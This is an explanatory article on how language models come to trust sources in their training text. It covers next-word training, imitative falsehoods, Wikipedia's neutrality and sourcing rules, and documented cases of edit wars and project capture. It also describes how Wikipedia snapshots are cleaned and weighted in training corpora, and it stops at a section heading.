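# How language models learn which sources to trust from uneven encyclopedia coverage

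## Encyclopedias as training text and what it means to trust a source

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Most of what they can state about the world comes from a training corpus, the text from which the model learns to predict words. Almost every large corpus includes Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write in more than 300 languages. Wikipedia is a reference work, a text that people consult for facts. Other reference works include Baidu Baike, the encyclopedia of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Grokipedia, the machine-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

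Each of these works varies in quality from article to article. Hundreds of careful readers may have corrected an article on the periodic table, while an article on a border conflict may reflect whichever side last won an edit war, a dispute in which editors keep undoing each other's changes. The training corpus includes both articles, along with web pages that copy or contradict them. The learning process, which involves no fact-checking, determines how much weight a model gives each source and whether the source deserves it.

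### Learning by predicting the next word

During training, software runs the model over a document and compares its forecast at each position with the word that actually comes next. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of one.) It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual word becomes slightly more probable. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write the quantity that training tries to make small, the cross-entropy loss, as:

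L(p̂) = E over x∼p of [ −Σᵢ log p̂(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x is a document from the training distribution p, xᵢ is its i-th word, and p̂ is the probability that the model gives to that word after the words before it. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the words that did follow, whether or not the sentence is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise notes that the statements in the corpus have no "true/false" labels and that the model gets only examples of fluent text.

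Suppose 100 documents contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and 90 continue with Canberra and 10 with Sydney. A model that cannot tell the documents apart reaches its lowest average loss, about 0.33, by giving Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. If it gave Canberra 0.99, its prediction would be closer to the truth, but its loss would rise to about 0.47. Suppose also that all ten mistaken documents come from one travel site with a recognisable style. The model can then bring the loss on this word close to zero by predicting Sydney in that site's style and Canberra everywhere else. It has learned which city the site names, but not that the site is wrong, because the losses would be the same if the two cities were swapped throughout the corpus.

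Some theoretical work on hallucination, the usual name for plausible but false output, defines it without regard to whether the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) analyses a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the document distribution can produce. If the corpus comes from Wikipedia, a model hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Under this definition, a model that reproduced a Wikipedia hoax article word for word would not be hallucinating.

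*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model would make errors even if its training corpus contained none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The model makes these errors by guessing at facts it hasn't learned. It can also learn errors from the corpus itself, and more training on the same text won't necessarily remove those.

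*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these "imitative falsehoods": false answers that are likely under the training text. The paper tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models in a family generally did worst. Lin and colleagues had kept many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 failed them, which complicates the comparison. But larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the problem, not the phrasing. The scores are out of date,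 since the models are from 2021 or earlier, but the mechanism still applies to any model that learns by imitating text.

More training of the same kind does not steadily make a model better at telling what is true from what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive saved versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its data and intermediate states. They showed each version correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it about claims where appearances mislead, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Successive versions switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true, even after trillions of words of training.

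### Later training, and the two places an answer can come from

The stage described so far, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pretraining a large model costs too much to repeat for every experiment, so researchers often fine-tune a finished model on invented documents or pretrain a very small one. The results may not carry over to a full-sized pretraining run.

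Post-training can add a signal about truth because human raters or automatic graders can mark an answer as wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* credits post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But the marks apply to answers rather than documents in the corpus, so anything a model learns from them about its sources is indirect. They can also distort the model's confidence. The same paper reproduces measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its rate of correct answers before reinforcement learning, but matched it less closely afterward.

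The facts in an assistant's answer can come from the model's weights or from its context. Knowledge in the weights is what the model can state without being shown a document. It dates from when the developers copied the training text, and the model has no reliable record of its source. Text in context is whatever is in the prompt when the model answers, such as a Wikipedia article that a search tool has just fetched. It often includes a site name and a date.

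A model's memory and its prompt can conflict. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo 3 film reviews with the labels reversed, so that praise counted as "negative", and then asked for the label of a new review. Some saved versions followed the prompt, and others used the usual meaning of the words. In another test, the answers in the prompt ran 1, 2, 3, but the correct next answer broke the sequence. The larger model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% while it trained on about 2% as much text as it had already processed. These are toy tasks on unfinished base models, but the results are a reason to doubt that any model has one fixed rule for choosing between its memory and its prompt.

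### Wikipedia's rules, and why developers prize its text

Wikipedia's oldest content rule is the neutral point of view (NPOV), which the English edition adopted in February 2001. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) stress that the rule requires an impartial summary of what reliable sources have published, which may itself be quite positive or quite negative. Editors should describe a controversy without settling it or retreating to a middle position. Under the principle of due weight, a view receives coverage in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its following among editors or the public. A minority view with serious published support gets a smaller share. A fringe claim, one that the relevant experts overwhelmingly reject, may get none outside an article about the claim itself. For example, the general article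 on the Earth leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article.

Verifiability is the rule that readers must be able to check each claim against a reliable published source. Even an editor who is certain of something may not add it until such a source has published it. Wikipedia's verifiability policy once described this as "verifiability, not truth", a phrase that now appears in a footnote. An article's accuracy therefore depends on the accuracy of its sources, and when they share a mistake, the rules give editors little room to correct it.

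English Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of the sources they argue about most. It sorts them into generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted, and links each rating to the discussions behind it. Bias alone does not make a source unreliable. A government's website may give only the official view and still be the best authority on what that view is. Ratings can also depend on the subject, so editors treat the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. The ratings are not meant to be final. In the podcast interview *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025), Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said that deprecating a source means preferring a better one, not banning it. The list's own wording is somewhat stricter, and tells editors that they should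 generally not use deprecated sources at all. Wales added that editors look at what a publication does after it gets something wrong.

These rules are strongest where the community is large. Johnson and colleagues found a page for the neutrality policy in 126 of more than 300 language editions. Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, presented a short common text for the rest, because many small communities lacked the time and experience to write their own. Johnson and Lescak (2022) point out in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* that editions also differ widely in what they count as a reliable source.

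Developers wanted this text because an encyclopedia offers edited prose on a huge range of subjects, in many languages, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, while most web pages are advertising, fragments or chatter. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists English Wikipedia among the "curated high-quality datasets" that its developers added to a lower-quality crawl of the web and sampled more often than their size alone would warrant. They judged Wikipedia as a whole, and this is common. Johnson and Lescak found that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article regardless of quality or subject, whereas the makers of tests often pick only the best ones. So an article that only three people have ever edited enters the corpus because other articles gave Wikipedia a good reputation.

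Wikipedia's editors hold Wikipedia to a stricter standard than the developers did. Their verifiability policy forbids citing Wikipedia, or mirror sites that republish its text, as a source because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### Reliability, trust and repetition

Source reliability is the share of a source's claims that are true. If a source is right 80 times in 100, a reader with no other information should give each of its claims a probability of 0.8. Trust is calibrated when it matches the source's reliability in this way. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain.

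The single figure can hide differences between subjects. Suppose 50 of the 100 claims are about chemistry, with 48 right, and 50 are about border disputes, with 32 right. Trust of 0.8 for every claim is then too low for chemistry (0.96) and too high for border disputes (0.64). Calibrated trust in an uneven reference work therefore has to vary by subject, which is also how Wikipedia's editors rate newspapers.

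Reliability also determines what to do when two sources conflict. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees with one that is right 60% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, the first is right with probability (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.73. The disagreement should lower confidence in the first source's answer, but that answer is still more likely to be correct. This calculation doesn't hold if the mistakes aren't independent, and on the web they rarely are, because so much text is copied.

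For a language model, "trust" has to mean something measurable. A model trusts a source if the source's claims shape its answers when nobody mentions the source. This is most likely to be confused with repetition, which is the ability to reproduce those claims when the prompt calls for them, as in "according to this website". Suppose a website says that a bridge opened in 1931. A model that has only memorised the page will supply the date when asked to continue the page. A model that has internalised the claim treats it as true when answering related questions, so it will also say that the bridge is older than the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937. A model may also trust a source it cannot repeat, such as a textbook that it draws on to answer correctly but cannot quote.

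It is hard to tell from the broken-mirror answer alone whether the largest GPT-3 treated the superstition as true or only continued the text the way web pages on broken mirrors usually do. Measurements inside a different model suggest that the second is at least possible. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier, using the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3 8B, separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and final layers. Yet the model gave a statement's correct ending a lower probability when the sentences before it were false than when they were true. The experiment covers one small model and one type of fact, which language a person speaks. The lower probability may arise because false statements tend to appear together in real documents, so a model that predicts well will expect more of them after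 the first few. If so, next-word training rewards some sensitivity to a text's reliability, but the model may use that sensitivity to continue an unreliable text with more false statements.

Whether a model's trust in sources is well calibrated depends on three things. The first is what the corpus contains, including which articles, from which date, in how many copies, and with how much text that disputes them. The second is what the model learns from that material, and in particular whether it can learn to discount a source that nobody has marked as poor. The third is how it answers when sources in the prompt disagree with each other or with what is stored in its weights. Failures at these points can look identical from the outside. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a treaty may have learned it from an outdated copy of the article, learned to favour the wrong website, or had the right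 date in its weights but repeated a wrong one from a document in the prompt.

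## How Wikipedia's quality varies by topic, language and time

A training corpus takes Wikipedia's articles as they stand on the day someone copies them. In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) estimated that close to 99% of English articles grow without serious conflict, as editors extend and correct each other's text. Religion and politics cause fights in every language, while other subjects are contentious in only one. Football, for example, sets off bitter disputes only on the Spanish edition.

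### How an edit war runs

In 2020, the first line of the English Wikipedia article on homeopathy called it a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine. Suppose an editor changes "pseudoscientific" to "disputed", and a second editor reverts the change. If the first editor then reverts that edit, an edit war has begun. Wikipedia's three-revert rule limits each person to three reverts on a page within a day, so a lone editor runs out of reverts before a group of opponents does.

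Editors usually handle a disputed change by returning to the earlier text, a process Steinsson (2023) describes in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*. They remove the change until its supporters win a consensus on the talk page, the public discussion page attached to each article. Consensus usually requires support from about two-thirds of the participants, with arguments that show some knowledge of the rules. If the few editors at the article can't agree, they can take the question to a noticeboard, where many editors who have never worked on the page join in. A deadlock favours the earlier text, whether or not it was right.

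If the reverts continue, an administrator can protect the page, which stops new users, or everyone except administrators, from editing it. Protection freezes whichever version is up at the time. Administrators can also block an editor from the whole site or ban the editor from one topic. English Wikipedia has about a thousand administrators. They are volunteers and generally need the support of 75% of voters to get the job.

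The final step in resolving a dispute is the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of about 15 experienced editors. It rules on how people behave and leaves the content of articles to discussion among editors. For example, it can punish someone for edit-warring over homeopathy, but it will not decide what the article should say.

### Measuring conflict

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so researchers can detect edit wars without reading the arguments. Yasseri and colleagues computed a short digital fingerprint of each version. If version 12 has the same fingerprint as version 10, the editor of version 12 has reverted the editor of version 11. Most reverts only clean up vandalism, so a simple count would say little about real disagreement. The researchers therefore kept only mutual reverts, which *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) defines as cases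 where each of two editors has reverted the other at least once. They then scored each article's controversy as:

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, and Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made. The formula adds up the smaller of Nᵈ and Nʳ for each pair, because a vandal rarely lasts long enough to make many edits, while a clash between two experienced editors suggests a serious dispute. The sum leaves out the top-scoring pair so that a feud between two people does not count as an edit war. E is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts.

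Suppose Ana has made 60 edits to an article, Ben 40, Cleo 25 and Dan 3. Ana and Ben have reverted each other, and so have Ana and Cleo, and Ben and Dan. The smaller edit counts in these pairs are 40, 25 and 3. Dropping the top pair leaves 25 + 3 = 28, and with four editors involved, M is 4 × 28 = 112. If Ana and Eve, who has 30 edits, also revert each other, M rises to 5 × 58 = 290. If only Ana and Ben had reverted each other, M would be zero.

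Yasseri and colleagues applied the measure to the English edition of January 2010. Of its 3.2 million articles, about 230,000 were long enough and had enough edits to be worth scoring. About 84,000 of these scored above zero, about 12,000 scored over 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored over a million. The article on the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both Korea and Japan claim, had seen major edit wars, while the one on Benjamin Franklin had a similar number of edits but had grown peacefully. Even in the fiercest edit wars, a few editors did most of the fighting. They fought in bursts, so the text of a disputed article can depend on the hour someone copies it.

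M measures conflict between editors, not error. An article can score high even if every sentence has withstood scrutiny from opposing editors. A low score may mean that editors agree or that one side has stopped editing.

### How fringe claims left English Wikipedia

Steinsson's study is about what happens when one side leaves. It covers the opening sections of 63 English articles on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, from health and climate to race and religion. Steinsson read a stable version of each from the end of every year up to 2020 and placed it on a five-step scale:

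1. The article presents the fringe position as normal, without criticism.
2. It presents an open dispute, in which A says one thing and B another.
3. It stresses the expertise of the critics but gives the fringe side room to rebut them.
4. It identifies the fringe view as fringe, for example by citing a scientific consensus, and still gives its supporters some space.
5. It states the mainstream position as fact and explains what is wrong with the fringe one.

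Articles moved up the scale over time, and none moved down. New articles also tended to start higher than old ones had. In the early years, the homeopathy article reported what advocates and critics said without taking a side.

Fringe claims entered Wikipedia because early editors read its neutrality rule as an instruction to describe the controversy. They accepted weak sources as long as the article named whose opinion it was giving. The rule's core wording was loose enough to support a stricter reading too, and editors split into two camps. Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mostly punished editors from the more lenient camp, officially for their behaviour. Guidelines on reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008) gave the strict camp rules to cite.

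Each defeat made editing less rewarding for the losers. Some broke the new rules and were soon banned, some drifted away, and some adapted. Those who stayed had more experience and greater numbers, which helped them win the next dispute. In a sample of hotly contested votes, Steinsson found that lenient voters had left or been sanctioned at a higher rate than strict ones. In 2017, with fewer opponents left, editors voted to deprecate the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, and they deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years.

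Two rival explanations are weaker. The change began long before the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump in 2016, so those events can't have started it. A wave of new editors didn't cause it either, because newcomers who ignore the established reading of the rules tend to lose their disputes. The study is limited, though, because Steinsson chose the articles and judged the wording by hand, and looked only at opening sections, which are a small part of each article. It also measures how firmly Wikipedia rejects fringe views rather than how many of its statements are true, though for homeopathy the two probably go together.

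A model trained on a 2005 copy of these pages would have seen different text from one trained on a 2020 copy. The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the better-informed camp will win. Steinsson points to the Croatian edition, which has the same core rules as the English one but very different content.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators and editors controlled Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right accounts of history. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an assessment in 2021. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Foundation's description of the group as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". The Foundation found that the group had systematically produced "overt historical revisionism",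 and it called the affair "project capture". The Record reported that the Foundation had banned one of the administrators, but the Foundation says the volunteer community imposed the ban.

One of the disputed articles was about Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Croatian-language Wikipedia* discusses the entry alongside the writings of an author, Leljak, who claims that 18,600 people passed through the camp and only 1,654 were killed. The memorial at the site lists more than 83,000 victims by name. Leljak's evidence included a prisoner's written recipe, which Leljak passed off as a dish the camp served to inmates.

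Croatian, Bosnian, Serbian and Serbo-Croatian each have their own Wikipedia edition, although speakers of one can read the others. The Foundation's report gave this as part of the explanation. An editor who lost an argument on the Croatian edition could move to one of the others. If many did, the better-informed side would have left, which is the reverse of Steinsson's mechanism.

But the neighbouring editions faced similar pressures, and nationalists did not take them over in the same way. A comparison of the four editions, reviewed by Bri and Bayer (2024) in *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, attributes the difference to governance. The Croatian edition was less open to outsiders and had fewer rules limiting its administrators. Four cases are too few to isolate a cause, but the contrast with English Wikipedia also fits this explanation. Its Arbitration Committee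 removed two administrators' powers between April and July 2023.

Outside help took about a decade to reach the Croatian Wikipedia. Editors from any language edition can open a request for comment on Meta, the site where the editions coordinate. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, quotes the assessment's conclusion that this system had failed in the Croatian case and that no adequate alternative existed. According to the assessment, this was a weakness of the whole Wikimedia movement. Any other small edition with a determined group of administrators would also have lacked effective outside oversight.

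### The Holocaust in Poland

Even a Wikipedia edition with a large community can fail this way on a narrower subject. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (Grabowski and Klein, 2023) accuses a small group of editors of spending a decade skewing English Wikipedia toward a Polish nationalist version of events. The two historians read 25 articles and nearly 300 related pages, such as talk pages and arbitration cases, and interviewed editors. They report that the articles overstated Polish suffering relative to Jewish suffering, played down Polish antisemitism while playing up rescues of Jews, implied that Jews had brought persecution on themselves, and exaggerated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis.

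Only a specialist would notice many of the errors. One editor wrongly captioned a photograph of a sign in Białystok as a Jewish banner welcoming the Soviets. Other errors concern which historians the articles cite. Grabowski and Klein counted far more citations to Richard Lukas and Marek Jan Chodakiewicz, whom they consider distortionist, than to leading Holocaust scholars whose work other academics cite much more often.

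Two of the accused editors, who write as Piotrus and Volunteer Marek, replied that the essay contained errors and left out much of their work. Nathan TeBlunthuis assessed these replies in a research column, TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer's *"Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the Holocaust" in Poland and "self-focus bias"* (2023). He accepted some of the objections, agreeing that the essay had undercounted academic citations to Lukas and omitted many useful contributions by the accused, some of which had removed distortions. But Klein's corrected citation table still supported the original conclusion, and TeBlunthuis judged the mistakes minor compared with the evidence that around a dozen editors had helped establish the distortion.

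Readers of the review kept arguing about Lukas in the comments. One pointed out that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum includes his book *The Forgotten Holocaust* in a reading list. Another replied that the list was only a bibliography of the museum's library, and that it also included an author who had since called COVID an attempt to replace Western culture with Jewish culture. The first commenter answered that her book on the list dates from 1997, well before she made any such claim. Rating a source takes this sort of work, and few editors are trained to do it.

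The dispute had already led to three arbitration cases or sets of sanctions. These included topic bans, which the committee later lifted, and a rule meant to keep out weak sources. When asked to enforce the rule, administrators often answered that this was a content matter outside their role. TeBlunthuis also notes that strict word limits on case statements favoured the accused, because explaining a distortion to a non-expert takes far longer than denying one.

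After the essay appeared, the Arbitration Committee opened a new case and announced its decision on 20 May 2023. Bri (2023) reports in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* that the committee reviewed only the editors' conduct and took no position on the history. According to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* (2023), the committee banned three editors, including Volunteer Marek, from the topic, with a right to appeal after a year. It also reminded Piotrus to be careful about contacting other editors off the site. A proposal to ban an editor from Wikipedia altogether failed. JTA's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute* reports that two of the three banned editors had been accused of distorting the history, while the third had tried to correct it and was banned for incivility.

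The committee also tightened the sourcing rule. If anyone removes a source that is not a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or the work of a reputable institution, nobody may restore it without first winning consensus. This is the part of the ruling most likely to improve the articles, because it lets an editor challenge a weak book without proving that another editor misbehaved.

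Klein told JTA that the decision "entirely missed the mark". She thought editors would conclude from it that they could falsify the past as long as they were polite. She wanted Wikipedia to consult professional historians. The committee has no power to settle historical questions, so her complaint is really that no one on Wikipedia has that power.

### Contradictions between articles

Grabowski and Klein chose a field where they expected problems, so their findings can't give an error rate for Wikipedia as a whole. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) instead used a random sample to study a narrower question, how often a fact in English Wikipedia contradicts something else in English Wikipedia. For example, one article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title attached to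 the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

The researchers drew 700 single facts from the edition of 1 November 2024. Their program, CLAIRE, used a language model to search the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting passages, and it flagged 44 of the facts. People then checked the flags and confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean between 38 and 122 million contradicted facts across the encyclopedia. The 3.3% is a lower bound, because nobody manually checked the 656 facts that CLAIRE did not flag.

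Semnani and colleagues give rates by subject of 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. All five are higher than the overall rate of 3.3%, so they probably rest on a different count, and only their ranking is safe to use. By these figures, the rate for history is about three times that for mathematics, a difference a model would miss if it trusted all of Wikipedia equally.

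Most of the contradictions are mundane. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed cases from Wikipedia's more important articles, 55% were numerical, and 23% involved numbers that differed by exactly one, often years. Another 11% came from different definitions of the same term, where both statements may be defensible. Contradictions also affect the tests that researchers use to grade language models. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for models to check against Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with another part of Wikipedia, so a model that finds the correct article could be marked wrong.

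Software could help editors clear up these inconsistencies. Eight experienced editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice. Without a person checking its work, CLAIRE was less impressive. Given one contradicted fact and one sound one, it rated the contradicted fact as more suspect about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also often treated two people with the same name as one person. CLAIRE ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current model would presumably do better.

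A contradiction count also misses errors that are consistent with each other. If a dozen editors rewrite thirty articles to fit the same false account, the articles won't contradict one another. The Croatian edition might well have had fewer contradictions after its capture than before.

### What other editions cover

Semnani and colleagues did not compare languages. Studies that do have mostly examined coverage, which is easier to measure than accuracy. Li, Farzan and López (2022), reviewed by Piotr Konieczny in the same column as the Holocaust essay, studied seven years of the main-page news sections of four editions. For 2,064 events, they found 2,064 articles in English, 1,760 in Spanish, 1,527 in Chinese and 1,379 in Arabic. They compared these with a database of worldwide news coverage.

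The Chinese and Spanish editions favoured events in their own regions more than the Arabic and English editions did, though over 90% of their news items were about other regions. The Arabic edition showed little preference for its own region and gave extra space to English-speaking countries other than the United States. English Wikipedia slightly under-represented events in Arabic-speaking countries. Larger editions also updated faster. All four editions are large, and the gaps are likely to be wider among small ones, where a few people may write most of the articles.

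A shortage of local editors can skew coverage even if nobody unfairly reverts their edits. The column also summarises a study by Schlögl and colleagues (2022) of 354 articles about the independence of former French colonies in Africa. The researchers worked out the locations of 23,408 editors, three-quarters of the total, and found that people in France had made most of the edits. Edits from France were only slightly more likely to stay visible than edits from the African countries concerned, so the imbalance came mainly from who edited the articles.

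### The dispute over political slant

Steinsson presents the strict reading of neutrality as the reason Wikipedia became reliable. Its critics see the same history as a takeover. Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales and drafted the neutrality rule, has said he meant for articles to report controversies and include a broad range of views. His reform programme, Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, begins with a demand to end decision-making by consensus. He calls Wikipedia's consensus "an institutional fiction" that hides dissent, and argues that true consensus became impossible once the community grew large.

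Steinsson's own paper contains some of the critics' best evidence. Editors rate the *New York Times* as reliable and the *New York Post* as unreliable, so if the *Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *Post* does not, they can now state in Wikipedia's own voice that it is one. Under the old practice, the article would have reported both views. One long-standing editor, with about 65,000 edits, blamed unequal treatment by administrators and policies that favour old media for what he saw as a liberal bias. Steinsson also counts support for conservatism, along with support for conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, as a mark of the "pro-fringe" camp. A critic could fairly object that this builds the conclusion into the categories, since a conservative view of tax policy is not a fringe claim in the way that homeopathy is.

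Defenders respond with the principle of due weight, under which an article should reject a claim that reliable sources mostly reject. Wales's account of deprecation is part of the same defence. The defence has some support in earlier research, cited by both Steinsson and TeBlunthuis, which found that editors with opposing politics tend to produce moderate articles because each side holds the other to the rules. But this works only when both sides are present, and Steinsson's main finding is that one side has been leaving.

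The disagreement is about whether editors' ratings of newspapers reflect accuracy or politics. To settle it, someone would have to count the errors in those newspapers without starting from Wikipedia's list, and Steinsson did not attempt this. Even a clear result would not resolve the whole complaint, because an article can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, and a reliability measure that counts true claims would rate that article as fully reliable.

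In 2025 the argument was also about organised editing. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that on 25 April the Arbitration Committee banned two editors from the site for conduct elsewhere related to articles on Israel and Palestine. The committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier, published by the *Journal*, about a Wikipedia channel on the chat server of the group Tech for Palestine. Some editors criticised the decision as toothless and slow.

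Even Grabowski and Klein disagree about how far such cases represent the rest of Wikipedia. Klein warned against using their essay to draw broad conclusions about antisemitism on Wikipedia. In a letter to the *Forward*, an American Jewish newspaper, Grabowski replied that their work would have no application unless people did extrapolate from it, because it had exposed the systemic weaknesses that made the falsification possible. Both have a point. The weaknesses he means, above all a court that won't rule on content, affect every English article, but 25 articles on one subject cannot show how often anyone exploits them.

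## Snapshots, mirrors and derived encyclopedias in the training corpus

Suppose the two editors are still fighting over the first line of the homeopathy article when a developer copies Wikipedia. The copy, or snapshot, captures only one version of the line, with either "pseudoscientific" or "disputed" in it and no sign of the other word. Software then reduces the page to plain text, the developer decides how many times the model will read it, and another program looks for other copies in the data collected from the web and tries to remove them.

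### What plain text keeps of a dispute

The Wikimedia Foundation offers complete copies of Wikipedia for download, but the usual file holds only the current version of each article. The revision history comes in separate, far larger files, so the record of reverts that Yasseri and colleagues used to score controversies does not normally reach a training corpus. A bad edit that lasts only a few minutes can end up in a snapshot, although English Wikipedia's filters and bots stop many such edits.

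Articles in the file are in wikitext, Wikipedia's markup language. Warnings to the reader are templates, short codes in double braces that the site turns into a banner or a tag when someone opens the page. An invented line might look like this:

`{{Disputed}} Homeopathy is a pseudoscientific{{Dubious}} system of alternative medicine.<ref>Smith 2010</ref>`

A visitor to the site sees a banner about the article's accuracy, a tag after the contested word and a footnote. A script that deletes templates and footnotes leaves only the sentence "Homeopathy is a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine."

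Cleaning scripts differ in what they keep. Johnson and Lescak describe one that removes only basic markup, another, used for Google's early language model BERT, that expands templates into text, and a third that discards tables, lists and reference sections because they rarely contain good prose. Expanding templates also affects whether ordinary facts are kept. Editors increasingly fill in a town's population from a central page, so the number may appear on the website but not in the article's wikitext.

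Two open corpora from June 2025 keep more Wikimedia material than most. Clayoquot and Bayer review both in *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands*. The Common Pile, from a group that includes the non-profit EleutherAI, uses March 2025 snapshots of English Wikipedia and seven sister projects, including their talk pages. Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, uses copies of the web pages with all the text that a visitor sees. It also turns entries from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, into statements with no source or date, such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary".

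| Sign of a dispute | Where Wikipedia keeps it | What usually reaches a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Revision history | Separate history files | Nothing |
| Talk page | A separate page for each article | Nothing, with exceptions such as the Common Pile |
| Warning banner or tag | A template in the article | Nothing if the script deletes templates |
| Footnotes | Code within the article | Often nothing |
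| Wording such as "critics say" | The sentence itself | All of it |

A model can reliably learn from an article's prose whether it describes a controversy or states a verdict, but it has much less chance of learning how hard editors fought over the wording. Talk pages help somewhat, but they are separate documents from the article, and they mix the argument with thousands of confident posts by people who were wrong.

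### How many times a model reads Wikipedia

Developers usually give each source a weight that determines how often its pages appear during training. Johnson and Lescak report that Wikipedia made up more than half of BERT's training text in 2018. Corpora have since grown far faster than Wikipedia, so developers who wanted it to remain a meaningful share of the training text had to repeat it.

| Model or corpus | Year | Times the model reads Wikipedia | Share of training text |
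|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.4 | 3% |
| The Pile | 2020 | 3 | 1.5% |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 2.45 | 4.5% |
| Common Pile | 2025 | 6 | 8.6% |

The Common Pile's share covers all eight Wikimedia projects. The figure for the Pile, EleutherAI's earlier corpus, is for one pass through the whole collection. Meta trained its LLaMA models on Wikipedia in 20 languages. GPT-3's training made less than half a pass through its filtered web crawl, so a sentence in a Wikipedia article was used about eight times as often as the same sentence on an average page of the crawl.

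The Common Pile set its weights by training a separate small model for 28 billion tokens on each source that was large enough, comparing how well the models performed, and raising or lowering each source's weight accordingly. Wikimedia's sites were 3.1% of the filtered text and received the highest weight, six repetitions. The lowest weight, 0.25, went to sources including the Library of Congress and the US patent office. A page from Wikipedia therefore counts 24 times as much as a page of the same length from a patent.

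That ratio reflects how useful each kind of text is for building a capable model, not how true it is. Eighteen other sources, including a recipe site and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, got the same top weight as Wikipedia. A patent's stilted legal prose counts against it even if every measurement in the patent is right. The weights also apply to whole sources, so the model trains six times on an article about a disputed massacre, just as it does on one about a chemical element.

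Wikipedia makes up a tiny share of a web corpus that doesn't repeat it. Clayoquot and Bayer point to an analysis in which it was the second-largest source, behind a collection of patents, with 0.19% of the tokens. A Wikimedia Foundation executive had cited that analysis to support the claim that Wikipedia is "almost always the largest source" of training data. Most of Wikipedia's influence on such a corpus may be indirect.

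### Filters that treat Wikipedia as the pattern of good text

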